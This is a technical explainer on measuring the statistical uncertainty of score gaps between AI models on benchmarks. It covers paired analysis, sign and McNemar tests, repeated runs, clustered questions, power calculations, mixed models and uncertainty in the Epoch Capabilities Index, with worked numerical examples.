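Several recent studies measured the correlation between models' mistakes question by question. This correlation is the part of ρ that comes from the draw of questions and the randomness in the answers. Chen compared 15 current models from nine families (groups of models from the same developer). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The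 last column of the table shows the variance formula applied to their results, assuming both scores have the same standard error.

| Study and task | ρ within a family | ρ across families | Reduction in the gap's SE from a shared family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 7% |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 7% |

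Having the same developer makes surprisingly little difference to how strongly two models' errors correlate, and the task matters more. Chen's average correlation across all pairs was 0.53 on MATH500 but 0.25 on GPQA Diamond, though the sets of models differed somewhat. At the lower correlation, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is 26% larger relative to that of a single score. Correlations also vary widely between pairs, from 0.16 to 0.60 among Kohli's nine models.

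Some published figures on agreement cannot serve as ρ. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, and that models from the same developer agreed more often. But two wrong answers both score zero whether or not they match, so that percentage does not measure how the scores move together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those correlations may not carry over to benchmark answers marked right or wrong, because a forecast's error is its distance from what happened, and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

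Questions that a model answered correctly but its direct successor got wrong are also evidence of errors the two do not share. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open-weight models, all of which raised average accuracy. Across these updates, the old models solved between 121 and 296 of the short programming problems in MBPP, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a 5.7% rate of such errors when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1 in judging search results.

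Such a rate gives ρ once the two scores are known. If the old model's score is a, the new model's is b, and the new model fails a share r of the questions that the old one got right, then

ρ = (a(1 − r) − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose the old model scores 70% and the new one scores 75%. If the new model fails 5.7% of the items the old model got right, the correlation ρ between their results is 0.68. If it fails 14% of them, ρ is 0.39. Even if it failed none of them, ρ would be only 0.88, because the two scores differ. For scores of 90% and 94%, the maximum is 0.76.

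Estimates of agreement are also uncertain. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found that the 95% interval for a closely related measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. A ρ calculated from one short benchmark may therefore be off by about 0.1.

Without question-level results for the pair, a ρ of 0.4 to 0.5 is a reasonable starting assumption for a model and its successor, and 0.25 to 0.5 for rivals, if one evaluator ran both models on the same questions in the same set-up. The value for successors may be too low because Chen's families mix large and small models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may have less in common than two consecutive versions of one model. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated runs of the same model, which is a practical upper limit. With one answer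 per question, a successor's results are unlikely to match its predecessor's more closely than two runs of the predecessor match each other.

### When adjacency weakens the argument

Those starting values no longer hold if the evaluation set-up changed between the two releases. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and now shows only results from the new version by default. Subtracting a predecessor's old result from its successor's new one would mix the effect of the upgrade with the difference between the models.

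Comparing scores from different editions of a list causes the same problem. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 66 and Fable 5 at 62, although it had published 64.9 for Fable 5 in June. The gap is 4 points using only the September scores, but 1.1 using the June score for Fable 5.

Lowering ρ does not fully correct for changes like these. The variance formula is for errors that are equally likely to favour either model, but a better scaffold, or training aimed at the benchmark, mostly favours the successor. The estimated gap is then too large, and a wider interval would still be centred on the wrong value. The best remedy for a changed scaffold is to rerun the predecessor in the successor's set-up. The best remedy for training aimed at the benchmark is to compare the models on questions written after both were trained.

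The gap between two rivals tested in the same set-up can therefore be measured more precisely than the gap between a model and its successor tested in different set-ups. If each rival's score has a standard error of 2.0 points and the correlation between their scores is 0.38, the standard error of their gap is 2.2 points. In the earlier example of a model and its successor, with 3 points of scaffold error in each score, it was 4.7 points.

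## Estimating the gap when both models answered the same questions

Evaluators who have both models' marks on every question don't need to assume a value for ρ. They can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each question and then average the differences, which accounts for the correlation automatically. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever practicable because it estimates the gap more precisely without further runs of either model.

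### The calculation

1. Match the two sets of results by question, and keep only the questions that both models attempted under the same rules.
2. On each question, subtract model A's mark from model B's. With right-or-wrong marking, the difference d is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if they agree.
3. Average the differences over all n questions. The average is the gap, and it equals B's score minus A's.
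4. Calculate the variance of the differences, divide it by n and take the square root. The result is the gap's standard error.
5. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval.

If each model answered every question several times, the subtraction uses each model's average mark on each question. If the questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, step 4 needs a different formula, given below.

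Mistakes in matching are easy to miss. If the two models' files list the questions in different orders, the estimated gap stays the same, but the standard error rises to roughly what it would be without pairing. A correlation near zero between two capable models' scores is therefore a reason to check the matching.

### A worked example

Two models answer the same 500 questions once each:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
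|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| A wrong | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

Model A scores 70% and model B scores 74%. Their 95% intervals run from 66.0 to 74.0 and from 70.2 to 77.8, so they overlap by almost 4 points. The formula for independent errors gives the gap a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from −1.6 to 9.6, so either model could be better.

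In the paired analysis, the difference is 1 on 40 questions, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 440. The average is 20/500, or 4 points. The variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average:

Var(d) = 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.1184

The standard error is √(0.1184/500), or 1.54 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points, so it now excludes zero even though the data are the same as before.

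The general variance formula gives the same answer. The two models are both right on 66% of the questions, while independent results would give 0.70 × 0.74, or 51.8%. The covariance is the difference, 0.142, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives a ρ of about 0.71. That is at the top of the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic found for frontier models, so pairing will help less with many real models.

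Pairing helps less when the models disagree on more questions. Suppose the scores were still 70% and 74%, but A alone was right on 41 questions and B alone on 61. The models would then disagree on 102 questions instead of 60, ρ would be 0.50, and the interval would run from 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

### Checking the result with the sign test

The sign test leaves out the 440 questions on which the models agree. If the models were equally able, each of the 60 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 60 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20. Here it is 0.013, or about 1 in 75. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

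When answers are marked right or wrong, this is also the exact form of McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, runs the test with one function from the Python library SciPy. For the worked example, the call is `binomtest(40, 60, 0.5)`.

A normal approximation to the sign test divides the difference in wins by the square root of the number of disagreements. Here that gives 20/√60, or a z-score of 2.58. The paired analysis gives 4/1.54, or 2.60. The sign test's z-score is slightly smaller because the test assumes that the true gap is zero, which makes the variance slightly larger. Wang shows that the bootstrap also gives very similar results. The bootstrap draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, recomputes the gap, and does this thousands of times.

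The three methods can still disagree in borderline cases. With the 61-to-41 split, the paired interval just excludes zero, but the exact sign test gives a p-value of about 0.06. It is better to report the interval than to rely on whether the result is statistically significant.

Testing more pairs of models makes it more likely that one gap will look significant by chance. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) tested four pairs on 546 patient descriptions. In one pair, only Gemini was right on 17 descriptions and only Grok on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. The Holm correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the others, raised the p-value to 0.104. An evaluator who picks the most striking gap from a list needs such a correction, but one who planned from the start to compare only a model and its successor doesn't.

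### What pairing removes and what it leaves

The gap's error has the same two sources as a single score's error: question noise (Wang's data noise) and prediction noise. The variance of the difference on a single question is

Var(d) = Var(b − a) + average of (vA + vB)

where a and b are the models' expected marks on a question over many attempts, and vA and vB are the variances of their answers around those expected marks. The first term is question noise. It is small if the models find the same questions hard, because b − a then hardly changes from one question to the next. The second term is prediction noise, which is independent between the models and therefore adds up in full.

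Suppose that prediction noise contributes 0.05 to each model's variance in the worked example, as it did for the earlier model that was unsure about 100 of 500 questions. It then makes up 24% of the variance in A's score but 84% of the variance in the gap (0.10 of 0.1184), because pairing removes most of the question noise and none of the prediction noise.

This also makes the standard error of the gap depend much less than that of A's score on whether the claim is about these 500 questions or the wider population they represent. With one answer per question, the standard error of A's score is 1.0 point for the fixed set and 2.0 for the population, while the standard error of the gap is 1.4 for the fixed set and 1.5 for the population.

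Wang found an even sharper contrast for models from training runs. On SWE-bench Verified, one model's score had a standard error of 2.2 points, with question noise alone accounting for 1.8. The gap between two models had a standard error of 1.9 points, with question noise alone accounting for only 0.22. (The parts combine as squares, so they don't add up to the total.) On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with 731 tasks, question noise fell from 1.3 points for one model's score to 0.25 for the gap. Pairing removed nearly all the question noise, but the total error hardly changed because the gap includes prediction noise from both models.

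Models from the same training run are unusually alike. On MATH500, question noise was larger relative to prediction noise when comparing finished models than when comparing models from the same run, but its standard error was still typically less than half that of prediction noise.

### A rule for when the question-level results are missing

Wang found that the standard error of a gap is usually about the same as that of one score, so the variance of the paired difference can be approximated as p(1 − p), the variance of one model's marks. In the worked example, this gives a standard error of 2.05 points and an interval from almost exactly 0 to 8.0. The true paired interval is narrower because these two models agree more than most pairs do.

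He explains the rule with a model in which both systems have the same chance u of solving a given question, and u varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Under this distribution, u is near 0 or 1 for most questions, so most are either very hard or easy for both systems. The average of u(1 − u) is p(1 − p)/2. Each system contributes that much prediction noise, so the variance of their difference is p(1 − p). The gap has no question noise in this model because every question is equally hard for both systems.

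The rule therefore describes typical pairs of similar models. It fails if a system reuses another's answers instead of generating its own, which probably explains two outliers on SWE-bench Verified. It also fails on multiple-choice tests where the models score close to chance. The rule is a good way to check a published gap, but an evaluator who has the question-level results should use them instead.

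### Repeated runs

Only more answers per question can reduce prediction noise. Wang's figures for HumanEval show how pairing and averaging work together for a model that solves half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
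| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the smallest detectable gap by a third. Together they reduce it by two thirds or more, because pairing reduces only the question noise and averaging reduces only the prediction noise.

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Without pairing, the bootstrap often put the wrong run ahead. With pairing and one answer per task, the z-score was 1.7, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005). If all the error remaining after pairing had been prediction noise, using five times as many answers would have multiplied the z-score by √5, to 3.8. The actual increase was close to that, so nearly all the remaining error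 was prediction noise. However, the averaged comparison is between two stretches of training rather than two particular models.

Run-to-run noise is large enough to hide a typical gap between adjacent models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in one scaffold averaged 23.9%, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If two models both had that standard deviation, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of 2.0 points from run-to-run noise alone.

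Newer models' scores also vary from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents modify web applications, reports three runs of each closed model. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each varied by about 0.025 between runs and Claude Fable 5 varied by 0.004. An estimate of this noise for one model therefore can't be applied to another, and three runs give only a rough estimate.

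The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers are consistent with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. They account only for run-to-run noise, so they apply only to claims about those 500 tasks. In practice, evaluations use fewer runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task and that DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, uses four.

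Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time, is not a substitute for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation at zero as at normal settings, because the software that runs the model and the tools it uses also introduce randomness. The setting also changed what they were measuring. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature. A model with a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right at a normal temperature will always get it right at zero, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. This removes prediction noise but increases the spread between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out.

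### What repeated runs can't show

Repeated runs leave question noise untouched, so even a lead that appears in every run may not carry over to new questions.

Averaging over many runs can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. If A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and B has a 61% chance, enough runs will show that B is ahead, but only by one point. That lead might not matter in use, because someone who can ask either model each question many times and take the majority answer will get nearly every question right.

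Repeated runs make it possible to estimate how much more averaging could reduce the error, but the variance of the averaged differences overstates question noise. With five answers per question, that variance in the worked example would be 0.0184 + 0.10/5 = 0.0384, about twice the question noise of 0.0184. Wang's correction subtracts the prediction noise that remains after averaging. When he tried five answers per question on MATH500, omitting the correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimate of question noise, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The interval for the gap should still use the uncorrected 0.0384, because the remaining prediction noise contributes to the gap's error.

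### Related questions

When questions come in related groups, or clusters, Miller's remedy for a paired comparison is to total each cluster's deviations before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √(ΣT²)

T is the sum of (d − gap) over the questions in one cluster, and Σ adds up the squares of T over all clusters. If every question is its own cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If disagreements within a cluster tend to favour the same model, the deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows.

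Suppose the 500 questions in the worked example concern 100 passages, with five questions each, and that B wins two questions on each of 20 passages, A wins two on each of 10, and the models agree on everything else. The squares add up to 116, so the standard error is √116/500, or 2.15 points. The interval now runs from −0.2 to 8.2 instead of from 1.0 to 7.0, so even this mild clustering makes B's lead uncertain again.

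Clustering affects the standard error of a single score much more on some benchmarks than on others. Besides the threefold increase on DROP, Miller found that the standard error rose by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in several languages, but by only 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test. The factor for a gap may be smaller, because when both models fail every question on a difficult passage, each has a cluster of wrong answers but the differences between them are zero. Applying the formula directly to the differences is therefore better than borrowing a factor from single scores.

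Published paired results often don't correct for clustering. Wang notes that SWE-bench contains clustered questions and that his figures don't account for them, so his standard errors may be too small. The sign test doesn't account for clustering either, yet *MameLoshnLM* applies it to individual words and word fragments, which are hardly independent within a sentence.

### How many questions a comparison needs

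Before running an evaluation, it is worth calculating whether it could detect the expected gap at all. Power is the probability that a test will find a real gap of a given size. Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σA²/K + σB²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the question noise in the paired difference, σA² and σB² are the models' prediction noise for a single answer (not a whole score), and K is the number of answers per question. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

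Miller's example has no prediction noise, an ω² of 1/9 and a gap of 3 points, so the benchmark needs 969 questions. The 1/9 repeats the arithmetic error mentioned earlier; his assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to about 727. Either way, a benchmark of a few hundred questions is too small to detect a gap of this size reliably.

For the pair in the worked example, with the split into question and prediction noise assumed above, the formula gives:

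| Answers per question | Gap's SE on 500 questions | Smallest gap detectable on 500 questions | Questions needed to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 9,300 |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 2.1 points | 2,200 |
| Without limit | 0.6 points | 1.7 points | 1,400 |

With one answer per question, a true gap of 4 points would have only a 74% chance of reaching significance. Finding no significant difference between adjacent models is therefore poor evidence that they are equal. The confidence interval shows how large the gap could still be.

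If new questions are available, adding them reduces the standard error more than collecting the same number of repeat answers. Five answers to each of 500 questions give a standard error of 0.88 points, while one answer to each of 2,500 questions gives 0.69, because new questions reduce the noise from the choice of questions as well as the noise in the models' answers. Repeats are still useful because good questions are expensive to write and check, and most evaluators have to use an existing benchmark.

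Adding questions reduces only the errors that vary from question to question. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that, when the main problem was that too few scaffolds had been tried, even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Small benchmarks

The bell-curve approximation behind the standard interval can mislead badly when the models disagree on few questions. Suppose models A and B answer 20 questions, and only B is right on 5 of them while A is never right alone. The gap is 25 points, and the paired formula gives a 95% interval from about 6 to 44, which excludes zero. But the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.06, the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level.

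Bowyer and colleagues tested this problem in simulations of paired results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On the small benchmarks, the intervals from the standard formula contained the true gap much less often than they should have. The bootstrap did not fix this, because it only resamples the same few results. Many current benchmarks are in this range. The mathematics competition AIME has 15 problems, and MLE Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75. The same problem arises with a large benchmark when an evaluator compares two models on just one of its categories.

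Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results. It describes each question by two correlated normal variables, one per model, and a model is right if its variable is above zero. It draws 10,000 combinations of the two true scores and the correlation from a prior, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed results. The middle 95% of the weighted gaps between the true scores forms the credible interval. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true gap about as often as they should. Treating the two models as independent in a Bayesian analysis is easier and still reasonable, but the intervals are usually wider. For clustered questions, they found that only a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size, and that Miller's clustered standard errors were too small when data were scarce.

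A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better. A simple version uses only the disagreements and starts from a flat prior, which treats every true share of wins for B as equally likely. If B wins 40 of 60 disagreements, the probability that its true share is above half is 99.5%. If B wins 5 of 5, the probability is 98%.

The second figure depends heavily on the prior. Someone who expects adjacent models to be close might use a prior equivalent to 18 earlier disagreements split evenly, which would put the probability at 85%. Bowyer and colleagues use broad priors so that the data determine the result, and they found that their intervals generally performed at least as well as the standard ones when the prior was wrong. But five disagreements are too few for a firm conclusion under any prior, so a report based on so few should show how the answer changes with the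 prior.

### Mixed models

Pairing compares two AI models at a time. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) analyses the results of many AI models together and gives each question a difficulty that all of them share. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies this approach to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

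Hardy and colleagues write out a model of this kind for agent benchmarks. When all models use one scaffold, it reduces to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = c + m + q + w

The left side expresses p, the probability that a model solves a question, as log-odds. On the right, c is an overall level, m is the model's ability, q is the question's easiness, and w is any special advantage the model has on that question. Subtracting A's equation from B's leaves (mB − mA) + (wB − wA). The q term cancels, as it does in a paired difference, but the special advantages remain as question noise.

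This cancellation happens on the log-odds scale, where equal steps don't produce equal changes in percentage points. An advantage of 0.2 in log-odds raises a 50% chance by 5 points but a 90% chance by only 1.7. A gap from a mixed model therefore has to be converted into percentage points before it can be compared with a paired gap.

The mixed model's main advantage is precision. It estimates each question's difficulty from all the models' results, and it can be used even when some models skipped questions or answered them more times than other models did. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found that intervals for accuracy on the wider population of questions were narrowest with the mixed model, wider with averages of repeated answers, and widest with the usual formula. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

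The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, for example that question difficulties follow a normal distribution. Leaving out w is risky with repeated runs, because ten answers to a question that happens to suit B would then count as ten independent pieces of evidence that B is more able. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions and use the estimated difficulties to help find faulty questions.

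The mixed model also splits the variance into parts, which helps in deciding whether to add questions or runs. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, the models averaged about 83%. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", results on "Penguins in a Table" varied more between questions and less between runs of the same question. Pairing should help more on the penguin task, if the same questions are hard for both models, and repeated runs should help more on the fallacies task.

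For two models with complete results on several hundred questions, a paired analysis is simpler than a mixed model and makes fewer assumptions. A mixed model is more useful when there are many models, missing results, or a benchmark whose questions need checking.

### Software

The paired calculation takes a few lines in a spreadsheet, and software tools are available for harder cases. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, correctly averages repeated answers through its `epochs` setting, according to Anthropic. Bowyer and colleagues provide their Bayesian intervals in the Python library `bayes_evals`.

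*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that compares two models in one call and returns the gap, a 95% interval and a p-value. It offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap and a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each question's difference to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. The library also resamples whole clusters and corrects for multiple comparisons. Its quick power calculation ignores pairing, so it usually overestimates how many questions are needed. A slower simulation lets the user enter how much of the difficulty the two models share.

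Chandrahas tried the library on nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs. Because only total scores were public, Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as independent. If each pair's question-by-question marks had a correlation of 0.5, all three gaps would have been significant.

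Such a correlation can be measured only if someone publishes the results for each question. The table that evalci reads has columns for the question, model and score, and optional columns for the category and run number. A developer who releases this table with the overall score lets others calculate a paired interval against any other model tested on the same questions.

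## Estimating the gap on an index built from many benchmarks

A paired analysis needs two models that answered the same questions, which often isn't the case. The older model was tested on benchmarks that its successor would now get almost entirely right, and the successor was tested on some that didn't exist when the older one came out. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can still compare them, because it estimates how hard each benchmark is and places all models on one scale. The estimated gap between two models then depends on the whole table of results, including other models' results.

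### How the index joins benchmarks

The index's logistic formula gives a model's expected score p on a benchmark from the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and its slope α. Solving it for the distance between model and benchmark gives

C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/α

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2. Model P takes only the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model R takes only the hard one and also scores 50%. We can't compare P and R from these scores alone, but model Q takes both benchmarks, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. That puts Q's capability about 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 5 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore about 15 points harder, and R is about 15 points more capable than P.

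Epoch AI's *Overview* describes this as stitching benchmarks together wherever models have been tested on more than one. In the example, R's estimated lead over P includes error from Q's scores. If Q had scored 20% on the hard benchmark by bad luck, that lead would have been 17 points instead of 15. A fourth model that had also been tested on the hard benchmark would have risen by the same 2 points, so its gap to R would not have changed.

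A real fit has many such bridges, but most combinations of model and benchmark still have no score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is less than a fifth of the possible combinations, or about seven scores per model. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

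### From one best fit to thousands of plausible ones

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This gives a single best estimate of each. To draw error bars, they varied one model's capability at a time and noted how far it could move before the fit worsened by 5%. Each bar shows how tightly the data constrain that model's capability, but it has no stated probability. Because each bar concerns only one model, it also doesn't show how two models' errors move together.

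Epoch AI has since replaced this approach with a Bayesian one. The report on the change came out on 4 November 2026, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's list of that statistician's publications. The September scores used earlier for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predate that report, so their 90% intervals don't come from the Bayesian fit.

In the new version, a model's score on a benchmark is its expected score plus random noise, and each benchmark has its own noise level. Epoch AI gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors and estimates from the data how much slopes and noise levels typically vary between benchmarks. The standard run draws 4,000 sets of all these values, and sets that explain the data well turn up more often. A model's published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its draws.

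Epoch AI's new fit uses a beta distribution for the noise. This distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes such scores to 0.001 or 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of cut-off affects the results. A short calculation illustrates this. At a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior for a typical benchmark, a perfect score recorded as 0.999 fits best with an expected score of 98.8%. If Epoch AI recorded it as 0.9999, the best fit would be 99.3%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that difference corresponds to 2.3 index points, although a model's other scores would reduce the effect. Moving the cut-off closer to 1 therefore increases the newer model's lead if only that model has a perfect score, but hardly changes the gap if both do.

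### What the anchors fix

The formula uses only the product α(C − D), so predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 points to every capability and every difficulty, or if we halve every difference C − D and double every slope α. Benchmark data therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a point is, and researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead fixes its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

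Every other model's error bar therefore describes its position relative to these two. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a point is one-twentieth of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The error bar on such a score is already an error bar on a gap, but to a much older model.

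An error in the unit is a stretch of the scale, so its effect grows with the gap. Suppose the true distance between the anchors is 20 points but the fit puts them only 18.2 points apart. Rescaling then stretches 18.2 to 20, and all other distances grow by 10% too. In other words, the unit is too small. A model that belongs at 170 moves up by 4.0 points and one that belongs at 174 moves up by 4.4, while the gap between them grows by only 0.4. The last column shows what the same error would do if the scale's zero were set by the model at 170 instead:

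| | True position | Unit error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held at 130 | Unit error, older model held at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | 126 |
| Older model | 170 | 174.0 | 170 |
| Newer model | 174 | 178.4 | 174.4 |
| Gap between older and newer | 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Changing the anchor moves the error from one model's score to another's, but the error in the gap stays at 0.4. The length of the published error bars therefore depends partly on convention. Anchors closer to the frontier would shorten the bars of the newest models and lengthen those of old ones, without any new evidence about either. Epoch AI has said it may revisit its anchors as models and benchmarks are added.

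### Subtracting within each draw

Since each draw places all models at once, finding the gap is simple for anyone who has the draws:

1. Take the two models' positions from the same fit, after rescaling to the anchors.
2. Subtract the older model's position from the newer one's within each draw.
3. Report the average difference and, for a 90% credible interval, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences.
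4. Count the share of draws in which the difference is above zero. This share is the probability, given the statistical model and its priors, that the newer model is more capable.

Six invented draws are enough to show the effect:

| Draw | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166.2 | 169.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 168.0 | 173.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 169.5 | 172.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 170.9 | 170.4 | −0.5 |
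| 5 | 171.8 | 178.0 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 173.6 | 180.5 | 6.9 |
| Average | 170.0 | 174.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Across the six draws, the older model's position ranges from 166.2 to 173.6 and the newer one's from 169.1 to 180.5. These ranges overlap by more than 4 points, but the newer model is ahead in five of the draws. The difference has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, whereas the formula for independent errors would give 5.2. The two positions have a correlation of about 0.8 across draws, and subtracting one from the other within each draw accounts for this automatically.

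The two columns must stay in their original order. If someone sorted each column from low to high before subtracting, the average difference would still be 4.0, but all six differences would be positive and the lead would look certain. Subtracting the ends of the ranges overstates the uncertainty. It gives a gap of −4.5 to 14.3 points, although every draw has a gap between −0.5 and 6.9.

Thousands of draws give a steadier answer than six, but successive draws resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. Epoch AI requires every parameter to have the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws. If a gap only just met that standard and the newer model led in 90% of the draws, that share would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so quoting it to a decimal place would make little sense.

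A reader who has only scores and intervals can either assume a correlation and use the variance formula or run the fit again. Epoch AI links to a public code repository, so outsiders can rerun the fit. Subtracting scores published at different times is not a substitute for either approach. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. The 10-point difference combines the gap between the models with any effect that the Bayesian method and two months of new data had on the scale.

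An analyst without a Bayesian model can use joint refits instead, which means redrawing the benchmarks, refitting the whole index each time and subtracting one AI model's score from the other's within each refit. The same four steps apply, but the share of differences above zero is not a Bayesian probability, and the spread of the differences may need a correction that depends on how the benchmarks were redrawn. Anthropic's version of the index has this problem.

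### When the two models took different benchmarks

Errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty cancel out of the gap between two models only if both models took that benchmark. Suppose each model's position is in effect an average over eight benchmarks, and the difficulty of each benchmark is uncertain by 3 points, independently of the others. If the models share all eight, that uncertainty doesn't affect the gap. If they share four, it gives the gap a standard error of 1.1 points, and if they share none, 1.5 points. This adds to the noise in the models' own scores, and the addition is noticeable when the gap between adjacent models is 4 points.

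Two models can also share fewer benchmarks than they appear to. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has an old and a new version, which Epoch AI treats as separate benchmarks with separate difficulties. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the old version, so it rescales old scores with 57% as the maximum, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If a predecessor has only an old score and its successor only a new one, FrontierMath compares them no more directly than two unrelated benchmarks would, and any mistake in the 43% figure affects only the predecessor.

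Another model-specific error comes from how Epoch AI selects scores. To capture the upper end of a model's abilities, it takes the highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and providers. Suppose a new model has results for four equally good settings, each with random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the four will be about 2.1 points too high on average. If the older model has only one result, its score doesn't have this bias, so the gap on that benchmark will also be about 2.1 points too large on average. The draws don't correct for this, because the fit receives only the highest score.

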